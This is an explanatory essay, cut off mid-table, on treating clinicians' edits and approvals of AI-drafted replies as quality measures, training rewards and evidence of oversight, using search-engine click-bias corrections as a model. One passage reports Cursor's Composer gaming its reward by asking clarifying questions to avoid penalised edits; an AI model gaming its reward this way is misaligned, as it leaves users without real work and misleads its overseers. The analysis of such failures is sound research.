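# Human edits and approvals of AI drafts as a measure of quality, a training reward and evidence of oversight

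## What a log of reviewed AI drafts contains and what it is used for

Many organisations have an AI model draft text and a person check it before anyone relies on it. Hospitals do this with visit notes and replies to patients, translation agencies with translations, and software companies with code. The reviewer can accept the draft unchanged, edit it or discard it, and the software logs the choice. Over months, the log grows to thousands or millions of human judgments on the model's work.

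Developers and managers use logs of reviewed drafts to estimate how good a model is, to train its next version, and to show that people oversee it. Each use depends on an assumption about what an edit or approval reveals about the draft. That assumption holds in some settings and fails in others, and the log alone is not enough to determine which.

### One entry in the log

The running example is replies to patients. Patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website tied to the clinic's electronic health records. WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St. Louis, counts more than 5 million such messages a year across its health system. A drafting tool reads each message, looks up parts of the patient's record and writes a suggested reply.

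*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how drafts were produced and used at a Dutch academic hospital. One model sorted each incoming message into one of four categories (general, results, medications, paperwork). Each category had its own prompt, to which the software added the message and selected facts from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. A second model, GPT-4, then wrote the draft. The doctor saw the message and draft side by side and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let anyone send a draft directly.

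Now imagine a clinic with a similar tool, where doctors can also send a draft unchanged. One entry in its log might look like this (the case is invented):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Context given to the model | Message: knee sore all week, may I take ibuprofen? Record: age 67, chronic kidney disease, takes lisinopril for blood pressure |
| Draft | Sorry to hear about your knee. Yes, you can take ibuprofen with food. Let us know if it is no better in a week. |
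| Final text | Sorry to hear about your knee. Please avoid ibuprofen: with your kidney disease and lisinopril it could harm your kidneys. Try paracetamol, and let us know if it is no better in a week. |
| Reviewer | Dr A, general practice |
| Time taken | 95 seconds from opening the message to sending the reply |

Real logs hold much the same fields. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used records from Stanford's health system containing the patient's message, the prompt, the draft, the clinician's reply, the date, the sender and the department. The Dutch team took its timings from audit logs, which automatically record who opened what and when.

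Dr A plainly caught a dangerous mistake, but real entries can be harder to interpret. In an example from Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, a patient with a recent norovirus infection had asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks had passed. The doctor's reply added some sympathy, named the test, advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. The log entry would look the same whether three weeks was a clinical error or four weeks was one doctor's margin of caution.

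### Corrections and faults

The *draft* is what the model wrote, and the *final text* is the version the reviewer approved, with or without edits. A *correction* is any edit or rejection of a draft, and an *acceptance* is the absence of a correction. The *correction rate*, *c*, is the share of drafts that reviewers correct, and anyone with the log can compute it. If the clinic's doctors review 1,000 drafts in a month, edit 150 and reject 50, then *c* is 20%.

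Those invented figures are more favorable to the model than the early pilots' results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists live trials in which clinicians used 12% to 36% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-universal need to edit drafts before sending them.

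Even the raw events must be interpreted with care, because they depend on which buttons the software offers. At the Dutch hospital, doctors chose "start with draft" for 529 of 919 replies, or 58%. But in 302 of those 529, less than a tenth of the wording matched between the draft and the final message, and the researchers suspected that some doctors had clicked the wrong option. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that a New York health system's tool drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that received no response. When a draft went unused because the message needed no answer, that is little evidence of the draft's quality.

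A *faulty draft* contains an error that a careful expert would insist on fixing. A clinic could adopt the definition in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), which covers errors that, left uncorrected, "could have affected the diagnosis, treatment, follow-up, or safety of a patient", and excludes errors of style, formatting or language. The ibuprofen draft is faulty by this standard. The *fault rate*, *e*, is the share of drafts that are faulty, and the log does not contain it.

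Learning what the log leaves out requires someone to check the drafts, as a physician at Stanford did by reviewing 100 of them against the patients' records. The physician found errors in 57. That figure doesn't estimate *e* for the whole system, because Chen and colleagues chose half the sample from drafts that an automated checker had flagged for errors, and they counted lapses of communication as well as clinical errors.

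Edits and acceptances are a form of *implicit feedback*, meaning behaviour that software records while people do their own work, rather than ratings they are asked to give. The two don't always change together. Afshar and colleagues (2024), whose trial Hu and colleagues summarise, recorded both clinicians' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and their use of the drafts. After the team improved the prompts, clinicians gave fewer thumbs down but did not use the drafts more often.

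### What people want from the log

One use of the log is to measure the quality of drafts. Suppose the clinic upgrades its model and the correction rate falls from 20% to 12%. The manager can conclude that the drafts got better only if the correction rate *c* rises and falls with the fault rate *e*. The two rates need not be equal. If doctors rewrite some sound drafts to suit their taste, the clinic can still compare two models, as long as the doctors are equally fussy and equally careful with both. But it cannot tell from the correction rate how many drafts were faulty.

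Both directions of error occur in practice. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some of them by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and one of the main kinds of edit adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. Such edits raise *c* even when the draft has no fault.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes drafts that need so much editing that they save no time from low-quality drafts that clinicians send unedited. Drafts of the first kind raise the correction rate. The second kind are more dangerous because they lower it and so look like successes. The paper's own measure avoids this problem by counting what a clinician would have to add to a draft and delete from it to arrive at a reply that a clinician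 had written independently. Most clinics have no such reply to compare with, only the text that the reviewer let through.

Training requires more of the log than measurement does. A developer can turn corrections into a reward, a score that training adjusts the model to increase. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company gives users a version of the model, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model and can release the result as often as every five hours.

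If a clinic uses doctors' corrections as a training reward, they have to remain a valid measure of quality as the model learns to avoid them. A clinic that only measures quality has a fixed model, and it is largely chance whether the doctors tend to miss the kinds of errors it makes. Training favours drafts that draw fewer corrections, so it rewards a draft with an error the doctors overlook as much as a draft with no error. Cursor had a related problem with its model Composer. Part of the reward depended on the code edits Composer made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

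Managers and regulators also use the log as evidence of oversight. A hospital that promises patients a doctor's review of every reply can point to a doctor's name and a click beside each message, but this is evidence of review only if the doctor checked the reply before accepting it. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report chapter from the UK's data protection regulator, shows that a person can click without properly checking. UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement, and the regulator asks whether a person could really influence the outcome and had the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers it examined believed that their use of automated scoring for job applicants passed this test, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated decisions. In one illustrative case, a manager studies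 the candidates whom the tool marks green but only glances at the red ones before clicking to reject each of them. The regulator counts those rejections as automated.

Researchers can make the same unsupported inference as employers. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues write that their adoption and editing figures imply safe use of the tool. But they measured how often doctors used the drafts, how much doctors changed them and how long doctors took, not errors in the messages that patients received. A correction rate near zero should worry anyone vouching for the review, even though it would please someone measuring quality.

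### The case for using it anyway

One good argument for using these logs is their low cost. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, contrast edits with the usual source of training data, in which a company hires annotators to compare pairs of answers and then has to check their work. People produce edits whenever they use a writing or coding assistant to draft something and then change it, so the supply grows with use. Edits are also easy to make, because a decent draft may need only a small change.

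A log can save many hours of paid expert review. In *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), nurse practitioners judged individual edits to hospital summaries, and 75 judgments took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. The Stanford log yielded 146,681 usable sets of message, draft and reply from three months of ordinary work. At that rate, expert judgments on all of them would take about 44,000 hours. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but paying experts to review every set would be unaffordable under any plausible adjustment.

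Edits are also more informative than ratings. From a thumbs down on the ibuprofen draft, the developer would learn that something was wrong with it, while Dr A's edit shows which sentence was wrong and what should replace it. Users often cannot write down in advance what they want, and Misra and colleagues point out that people may not even be aware of their preferences until a draft violates them.

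A production log is also realistic, because it records real users doing real tasks. Developers can build convincing imitations of a computer system for a model to practise on, but Jackson and colleagues regard the user as the hardest part to imitate. Their results suggest that the log provides a useful training signal. In a live comparison, training on it raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

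Finally, the advocates argue that users have a stake in the result. Someone who needs the email or the program to work has a reason to fix it properly, so Misra and colleagues infer that the edits will be of reasonable quality. They did not test this, because their experiments used simulated users. The inference seems more plausible for a programmer, who will have to deal with any bug left in the code, than for a doctor answering messages. The patient bears the consequences of a wrong answer about ibuprofen, and the doctor has a competing interest in getting through the inbox.

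Even a careful edit can be a poor training example, because clinicians sometimes correctly add information that the model never received. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in a corpus from a commercial medical scribe contained such information, such as something the clinician knew but nobody had said aloud.

### What an acceptance leaves open

If Dr A had sent the ibuprofen draft unchanged, the log would show an acceptance, as it would for a flawless reply. An acceptance may mean that the draft was good, that the doctor did not read it, or that the doctor read it and missed an error.

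Some of the evidence that people skip the reading is self-reported. Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI tools for clinical documents at least weekly. These users said they checked on average 70% of the outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Nearly two thirds had come across at least one clinically relevant error, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. The sample is small, and most respondents used ChatGPT instead of a tool built into the record system. Still, people have little reason to understate their diligence, so the share they actually checked may well be lower.

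Timings are weak evidence of whether someone read a draft. Dutch doctors who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between viewing the message and starting the reply, against 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. The extra 19 seconds would be enough to read a draft of about 50 words. But the interval includes time spent on the patient's message as well as the draft, and a median doesn't show whether the doctor read the draft before a particular reply that went out after five seconds. The New York researchers, quoted by TechTarget, said it was "difficult to determine with certainty" whether anyone had read the drafts that clinicians left unused. They also estimated that reviewing a draft more than doubles the time spent on a message compared with reading the patient's words alone, which gives clinicians a reason to skip it.

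The clinic's log could be identical under very different fault rates. Suppose that, of the 200 corrections to its 1,000 drafts, 100 repaired faults and 100 changed sound drafts. If all 800 accepted drafts were sound, the fault rate is 10%. If 150 of them contained errors that went out to patients, the fault rate is 25%. The correction rate is 20% in both cases.

The reason those 150 got through also matters. More time per message might help if the doctors never read them, but it would do little for a doctor who read the whole ibuprofen draft without thinking of the patient's kidneys.

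## How search engines learned to read biased clicks

Search engine developers had the same difficulty with clicks. They wanted to use clicks to improve rankings, because paying people to judge results is slow and expensive. But a result without a click may be irrelevant, or it may be so low on the page that nobody saw it. People may also click the top result simply because it is at the top. Over two decades, researchers found ways to measure these effects and correct for some of them, and part of that work also applies to approvals of AI drafts.

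### What people look at before they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded where people looked as well as what they clicked. They gave students at Cornell University ten tasks to complete with Google, such as finding the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan or the location of the tallest mountain in New York. An eye tracker picked up fixations, the pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in most of what they read.

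In the first phase, 34 students searched with Google's ordinary results, and the tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. The second phase had 22 more students, with usable data for 16. This time, software between the students and Google changed the order of the results for some students. One group saw the normal order, one saw the top two results swapped, and one saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse. When the researchers asked afterwards, no student had suspected anything.

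The researchers also needed a standard to compare the clicks with. Five judges read the summaries of the results in shuffled order and ranked the results by how promising they looked. When two judges each had a preference between the same two results, they agreed 89.5% of the time.

Students looked at the first two results about equally often. They looked at lower results less often, with another drop after about the sixth, where they had to scroll. Lower results therefore had fewer chances of being clicked, however good they were. Researchers now call this effect *position bias*.

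Students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more, which position bias can't explain. Google might have put the better result first, so the researchers compared the clicks with the judges' rankings. On pages in normal order where a student clicked only one of the top two results, the first result got the click on 19 of the 20 pages where the judges preferred it, while the second got it on only 2 of the 7 where they preferred that one. If students had gone by relevance alone, the better result would have been clicked about equally often in both cases. These counts are small, but the results were similar on the swapped pages, at 15 of 16 and 7 of 17. Joachims and colleagues called this *trust bias*, meaning that people judge an item better than it is because they trust the system that put it forward.

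The reversed pages showed a third effect, *quality bias*, in which a click depends on how good the other results are. The judges had ranked the results, with 1 as the best. For clicks on the top five positions, the average rank of the clicked result was 2.67 on normal and swapped pages and 3.27 on reversed pages, so students settled for worse results when the page offered worse ones. But they did notice the difference, since on reversed pages they looked at more results, clicked further down and clicked less often (0.64 times per query, against 0.80 on normal pages).

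So relevance affects clicks, but a click doesn't show that a result is relevant in any absolute sense. Joachims and colleagues had more success with comparisons. Suppose someone skips the second result and clicks the third. People mostly read down the page, so this person probably saw both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way matched a judge's preference 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for a second judge. They were about as accurate on the swapped pages (79.6%) and the reversed ones (83.0%). Trust in Google can't easily produce such a preference, because the user passed over a result that Google had ranked higher.

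Another rule shows why that matters. It treated a clicked result as preferred to an unclicked one directly below it, and it was 84.1% accurate on ordinary pages. But that rule mostly confirms Google's existing order. A user who always blindly clicked the first result would have scored 62.4%. On reversed pages, the rule's accuracy fell to 70%.

The skipping rule can only produce preferences that go against the existing order, so a ranking system trained on them alone tends to reverse that order.

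### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, kept all the clicks and gave them different weights. They started from a simple model of how a click comes about. A user clicks a result if they examine it, meaning that they look at it at all, and find it relevant:

P(click) = P(examined at rank *k*) × P(relevant)

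The probability that a user examines a result, θ, depends only on the result's rank. The probability that the result is relevant, γ, depends only on the search and the result, so P(click) = θγ. Researchers also call θ the *propensity*, the probability that the log could have recorded the user's opinion of the result.

Suppose 40% of the people who make a certain search would find a certain page relevant, and users examine rank 1 90% of the time and rank 5 30% of the time. If 1,000 people get the page at rank 1, about 360 will click it, compared with about 120 at rank 5. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) divides each click by the propensity (the probability of examination) at the rank where it happened. This gives 360 / 0.9 = 400 at rank 1 and 120 / 0.3 = 400 at rank 5, both of which match the number of people who would find the page relevant.

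This works for any values of θ and γ. Let *c* be 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The average value of *c* is the probability of a click, θγ, so the average value of *c*/θ is θγ/θ = γ. An estimate whose average equals the true value is called *unbiased*. The estimate from any single log will still be somewhat above or below γ by chance, but the errors shrink as the log grows.

A developer usually wants to know which of two rankings is better, and can use the same method to find out. One measure of a ranking is the sum of the positions of all the relevant results, where a lower sum is better. To estimate this sum for a new ranking from old clicks, the developer divides each clicked result's position in the new ranking by θ, the propensity of the rank where the user originally saw it, and adds up these values. A relevant result enters the estimate with probability θ and then contributes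 its position divided by θ, so on average it contributes its position, as it would if the developer had known it was relevant.

Unclicked results add nothing to the sum, so the developer never has to decide whether the user disliked them or never saw them.

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) sets out the three assumptions on which the proof rests. The click model must be right, the propensities must be known, and none of the propensities can be zero. A result that nobody could have examined gets no clicks, so there is nothing to reweight.

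Very small propensities also make the estimate unstable. If users examine a rank 1% of the time, each click there counts a hundred times, so a few chance clicks can dominate the estimate. Developers usually respond by *clipping*, which means raising every propensity below some floor to that floor. This makes the estimate steadier but brings back some bias. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, finds it surprising that researchers emphasise their proofs of unbiasedness and then use clipped, biased versions of their estimators in experiments.

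Simulations with artificial clicks show how well the weights work when the model is right. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues in 2016, a system trained on unweighted clicks stopped improving no matter how many clicks it received. With IPS weights, the system kept improving and came close to one trained on complete, error-free relevance labels. The unweighted system did better only when there were few clicks. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could hurt the system because it gives too much weight to rare clicks.

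IPS can also tolerate some careless clicking. Users may sometimes click an irrelevant result that they have examined. If they do so equally often at every rank, the estimated scores will be wrong, but the better ranking will still score higher, because every ranking has to place the same results and the careless clicks raise all their scores equally.

### Measuring propensities with swaps

An ordinary log records clicks but not whether anyone looked, and few search companies can put an eye tracker in front of their users. Swapping results at random gets around this. Before showing a page, the search engine sometimes exchanges the top result with the one at, say, rank 5. Because chance decides when this happens, the results that stay at the top and those that move down are equally relevant on average. Under the examination model, the ratio of their click rates is

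θ₅γ / θ₁γ = θ₅ / θ₁

and the unknown relevance cancels out. If formerly top-ranked results get clicks 30% of the time at rank 1 and 10% at rank 5, users examine rank 5 a third as often as rank 1. This ratio is enough for comparing rankings, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant doesn't change which ranking wins.

Joachims and colleagues tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. The lowest propensity they found was about 0.12 times that of the top rank. They then trained a ranking system on about 7,200 clicks from 21 days of ordinary use, weighted accordingly. In a live test, the new system did significantly better than the hand-tuned ranking the search engine had been using.

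Swaps make search worse for some users by putting a good result where they are unlikely to find it. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to avoid them. Companies often run several ranking systems at once to compare them, and two systems will often put the same document at different ranks for the same query. If the company assigns queries to systems at random, these differences provide the same kind of evidence as a swap experiment. The method mainly requires that the systems receive the same mix of queries.

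They checked the method against experiments that deliberately swapped results on two real search engines. On a search engine for scientific papers, three ranking systems handled the queries, and about 93% of the documents appeared at different ranks in at least two of them. The method's estimates mostly fell within the swap experiment's margin of error and had a narrower margin themselves. On Google Drive, two systems gave identical top-five lists for three quarters of the queries, but the remaining data were enough to come close to the swap results. Taking the click rate at each rank as its propensity gave the worst estimates, because a good search engine puts relevant results at the top, where they get more clicks for both their relevance and their position.

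### Correcting for trust

The 2005 experiment had already found a problem that examination can't account for. Students saw the top two results equally often and still favoured the first. Vardasbi and colleagues handle this with a fuller click model, which they took over from earlier work. It includes two further probabilities. The first, ε⁺, is the chance that someone who examines a relevant result clicks it. The second, ε⁻, is the chance that someone who examines an irrelevant result clicks it anyway. Both can change with rank, and trust bias shows up as a high ε⁻ near the top. The probability of a click is then

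P(click) = θ(ε⁺γ + ε⁻(1 − γ))

Collecting the terms that contain γ gives

P(click) = αγ + β, where α = θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻) and β = θε⁻

Here β is the click rate a completely irrelevant result would get at that rank, and α is how much higher the rate would be for a completely relevant one.

Take an item that 20% of searchers would find relevant (γ = 0.2), and suppose the search engine shows it at rank 1 to some users and at rank 5 to others. The values of θ, ε⁺ and ε⁻ are invented:

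| | Rank 1 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of examination, θ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Clicks if examined and relevant, ε⁺ | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Clicks if examined and irrelevant, ε⁻ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| α = θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻) | 0.495 | 0.24 |
| β = θε⁻ | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Click rate, αγ + β | 45.9% | 7.8% |
| IPS estimate, click rate / θ | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Affine estimate, (click rate − β) / α | 0.2 | 0.2 |

IPS overestimates the item's relevance at both ranks, but by much more at rank 1. Dividing by θ removes the effect of examination and leaves ε⁺γ + ε⁻(1 − γ). At rank 1 this is 0.19 + 0.32, so most of the estimate comes from people who clicked even though the item was no use to them.

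The error can put items in the wrong order. A second item with γ = 0.4, shown only at rank 5, would get clicks 12.6% of the time, which gives an IPS estimate of 0.42. An engine that relied on IPS would place it below the first item, whose estimate from rank 1 is 0.51, even though the second item is twice as relevant.

Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no set of IPS weights can solve this problem, because the right weight for a click depends on the item's relevance, which the weights are used to estimate. Suppose two items are equally relevant, but one is always at rank 1 and the other always at rank 5. Fair weights must give them equal scores, however relevant they are. With the values in the table, two completely irrelevant items would get click rates of 36% and 3%, so a click at rank 5 would have to count 12 times as much as one at rank 1. It would have to count 5.9 times as much for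 two items with γ = 0.2, and 3.2 times as much for two completely relevant items.

The only exception is when ε⁺ and ε⁻ fall by the same proportion from one rank to the next, in which case trust has the same effect as examination. In the example, ε⁺ falls by about 5% between rank 1 and rank 5, while ε⁻ falls by 75%.

Swap experiments have the same problem. If the search engine swapped the item with γ = 0.2 between the two ranks, the ratio of its click rates would be 7.8 / 45.9, or 0.17, while the true ratio of the propensities is 0.3 / 0.9, or 0.33. Relevance no longer cancels out of the ratio, because β doesn't depend on relevance.

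Trust bias adds clicks, and multiplying by a weight can't undo an addition. The solution is to subtract first. The *affine correction* replaces each *c* by

(*c* − β) / α

The average value of *c* is now αγ + β, so the corrected value averages (αγ + β − β) / α = γ. "Affine" describes a calculation that multiplies by one constant and adds another.

Each click at rank 1 in the example counts for (1 − 0.36) / 0.495, or about 1.29, and each time a user gets the page and doesn't click the item counts for about −0.73. A missing click, which IPS ignores, lowers the score, especially at ranks where people click almost anything. If β is zero at every rank, there is no penalty and the method is the same as IPS. If α is zero, users are just as likely to click irrelevant results as relevant ones, and no correction can recover relevance from their clicks.

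In simulations with up to 8 million clicks, the affine correction produced better rankings than IPS in every setting once there were more than a million clicks. With fewer clicks, it did about as well or slightly worse. IPS never matched a system trained on the true relevance, but the affine correction came close unless position bias was extreme.

### When the parameters are wrong

All of this assumes that someone knows α and β. If a developer uses the wrong values, which can be written α′ and β′, the estimate of γ will on average be off by

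((α − α′)γ + β − β′) / α′

as Oosterhuis shows. Mistakes about β matter most where α is small. In the example, setting β too low by 0.02 raises the estimate by 0.04 at rank 1 and by 0.08 at rank 5.

Vardasbi and colleagues also estimated the parameters from the simulated clicks. Their best method underestimated α at every rank but the first, yet the rankings were nearly as good as with the true values. Part of the reason may be that getting α wrong by the same factor at every rank scales all the scores without changing their order. But anyone who wants to know the actual level of γ, such as the share of users who found a result relevant, needs an accurate α.

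Perfect parameters don't help if the click model has the wrong form. Oosterhuis examined all methods that adjust each click or missing click separately and then take an average, including IPS and the affine correction. He proved that they can be unbiased only if, for a given way of showing the item, the click rate is a straight-line (affine) function of relevance. If users instead read the whole page and choose one result with a probability equal to its share of the page's total relevance, the chance of a click rises steeply with relevance at first, then levels off as the item accounts for most of the total. None of these methods can correct such clicks, and quality bias may well work in a similar way.

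### When the log can't reveal them

Sometimes the log doesn't contain enough information to find the parameters. For example, a page might always appear at rank 1 and get clicks from 30% of users. Perhaps everyone examines rank 1 and 30% find the page relevant, or perhaps 60% examine it and half of those find it relevant. Both explanations predict the same log, so more entries wouldn't help to choose between them.

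*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) works out when this happens in *two-tower models*, which are popular in industry. Such a model calculates one score for a result's place on the page and another for its relevance, adds them and converts the sum into the probability of a click. If one document appears only at rank 1 and another only at rank 2, the developer can raise a rank's score and lower the score of the document shown there by the same amount without changing any prediction.

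The ambiguity goes away if enough documents appear at more than one rank to link all the ranks, either directly or through other ranks. Similar documents at different ranks can also provide these links if the model assumes that similar documents are about equally relevant, but they are harder to find the more characteristics the model takes into account. A search engine that always gives the same answer to the same query will never show a document at more than one rank for that query, however long it runs.

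The old ranking can also make errors in the click model worse. Hager and colleagues proved that the ranking does no harm if the model is right and the log is sufficient to determine its parameters. If the model is wrong, and its errors are related to where the old ranking placed documents, its estimates can be less accurate than if the results had been shown in random order. In one simulation, the old ranking used 136 characteristics of each document, but the new model had only 100 of them. The model's estimates of position bias were wrong, and they got worse as the ordering became less random. The same can happen in a company if undocumented business rules once pushed certain results to the top.

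### The tests on Baidu's search data

Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from simulations, where researchers generate the clicks and so know that their model of the user is more or less right. The largest public test with real clicks uses data from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. The dataset contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions and, for about 7,000 queries, documents that experts rated for relevance on a scale from 0 to 4. Researchers can train a ranking system on the clicks and compare its rankings with the experts' ratings.

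The team that released the data found that the standard corrections for position bias helped little or not at all. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, had three reasons to doubt that result. The original systems had scored lower than a random ordering, the IPS test had used ready-made propensities rather than ones measured on Baidu's users, and placeholder entries made up about a fifth of the data. So they cleaned the data, estimated the position bias and trained new systems on about 1.8 million sessions.

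The table gives some of their findings. The score adds up the experts' ratings of the top ten search results, with less weight for lower positions, so higher is better.

| Ranking method | Without correction | With IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 | – |
| Trained on clicks, one result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Trained on clicks, whole list at once | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Trained on clicks with LambdaRank, which learns from pairs of results | 8.23 | – |
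| BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, not trained on clicks | 9.54 | – |

IPS made one system slightly worse and another slightly better, while the choice of training method made a much larger difference. When Hager and colleagues trained whole language models on the clicks instead of small ranking systems, IPS did more harm, lowering the best score from 8.48 to 7.45. BM25, which mainly counts how often the query's words occur in a document, beat every system trained on clicks.

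The corrections partly worked, since the corrected systems predicted users' clicks better than the uncorrected ones, but they didn't produce rankings that the experts liked more. A lack of position bias doesn't explain this, because several different methods found a strong bias and agreed on its size.

One possible explanation is that the training and test data were too different. Users had clicked on top-ten results, while the experts had rated documents drawn from the top thousand, and only about 13% of the experts' queries occurred in the training data. Another is that position wasn't the only bias. Hager and colleagues tested only corrections for position bias, so their results don't show how well the affine correction would work. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) also describes the biases in real clicks as more complex than position bias, and notes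 that position and relevance are closely tied because good search engines put relevant results first.

Later work has made modest progress on the same data. *RewardRank* (2025) describes a system that learns from whether users clicked any result in a list. The system scored 8.42, against 8.23 for LambdaRank. Its score is still slightly below that of the language model Hager and colleagues trained on uncorrected clicks, and far below BM25's.

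The experts' ratings may also be a poor measure of what users want. Someone searching may be in the middle of a longer task, with needs that an expert who sees only the query can't guess. In that case, clicks could be a good guide to what users want even if they predict the ratings poorly. Correcting for bias would then bring the estimates closer to the users' judgments, but not necessarily to the experts'.

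## Applying the click model to approvals and edits

Most parts of the click model have a counterpart in the review of AI drafts. Examining a search result corresponds to reading the draft, and the result's relevance corresponds to the draft's soundness. The counterpart of trust bias is a reviewer letting an error through because the system is usually right.

Many conditions of the review can affect how closely a reviewer reads a draft, much as rank affects whether a searcher examines a result. These include the draft's place in the queue, how long the reviewer has been working, and whether the software highlights doubtful words or selects "accept" in advance.

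Such details can have large effects. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators correct machine translations, some with possible errors highlighted. Among those translating from English into Italian, the ones who saw highlights edited more than twice as much as the ones who didn't, regardless of which method chose the words to highlight. But only three of them worked without highlights, so personal habits may explain part of the gap.

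In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations, with five workers per quote. When the workers had no help, all five chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, all five chose between 28% and 38% of them, and the share was highest when the interface had already selected the labels.

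### Unread drafts look like approvals

The click model needs one important change here, because inattention reduces clicks but adds approvals. A search result that nobody looks at gets no click, even if it is good. But a busy doctor can send a draft without reading it, so an unread draft is usually logged as accepted even though nobody has judged it.

Suppose 20% of a clinic's drafts are faulty, and its doctors read only 30% of drafts but catch every fault in those. Out of 1,000 drafts, they accept 700 unread and 240 of the 300 they read, so the logged acceptance rate is 94%. An analyst who treated acceptances as clicks and applied inverse propensity scoring would divide 0.94 by 0.3, the chance that a draft is read, and get an impossible estimate that 313% of the drafts are sound.

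Corrections do behave like clicks, because they happen only when someone reads the draft. They take the place of clicks in the model, and the fault rate *e* takes the place of relevance. The doctors correct 60 drafts, or 6% of the total, and dividing 0.06 by the share of drafts they read, 0.3, gives the true fault rate of 20%.

All this depends on what the software records when the reviewer ignores a draft. At the Dutch hospital, a doctor who started a blank reply without reading the draft left an entry that looks like a rejection, so inattention could make the drafts seem worse than they were.

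*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to chatbot logs. In this model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. People often copy factual answers but rarely copy conversation, however much they enjoy it, so a missing copy isn't a clear sign of dislike. The method estimates the probability of liking and the probability of acting from the text of the exchange, and it is unbiased if those estimates are right. It was tested on datasets of explicit ratings with simulated missing feedback, so it is less clear how well it would work on a real log.

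### The correction rate as an equation

Reviewers correct faulty drafts with probability *s*, the *detection rate*. They also edit or reject sound drafts with probability *f*, the *needless-edit rate*. Since a share *e* of the drafts is faulty and the rest, 1 − *e*, is sound, the correction rate is

*c* = *s*·*e* + *f*·(1 − *e*)

This has the same form as the click model with trust bias, where *s* was θε⁺ and *f* was θε⁻. Trust adds clicks in search, but in review it lowers *s* by leading people to pass faulty drafts they would otherwise correct. The false events that the affine correction subtracts now come mostly from reviewers' tastes and local habits.

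The detection rate is itself a product:

*s* = P(reads the draft) × P(notices the fault and acts, given that they read it)

In radiology, many errors happen after someone has looked in the right place. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes research by Kundel and Nodine on radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In 25%, they looked for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers took as a failure to recognise it. In the other 45%, they looked for longer and still dismissed it.

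If doctors missed 40 out of 100 faults in these proportions, they would never look at 12 and would catch 60 of the other 88. The detection rate would be 0.88 × 0.68, or 0.6. Making the doctors look at every fault would raise it only to about 0.68.

The 600-millisecond limit is crude because, as *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out, some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. But the review also cites a study in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed, so the general point that people can miss what they look at doesn't depend on the limit.

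Even a reviewer who notices an error may not act on it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had filled in. When they had to supply the right answer for each label they marked as wrong, they let more errors through. They also changed fewer labels that were already right, so the extra work lowered both *s* and *f*. A clinic might see the same effect if rejecting a draft meant writing the reply from scratch.

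### Two teams with the same correction rate

Two hypothetical teams each review 1,000 drafts, with each team's drafts coming from a different model. Both teams have a correction rate of 5% and a needless-edit rate of 3%, but Team A catches 90% of faulty drafts and Team B catches 20%.

| | Team A | Team B |
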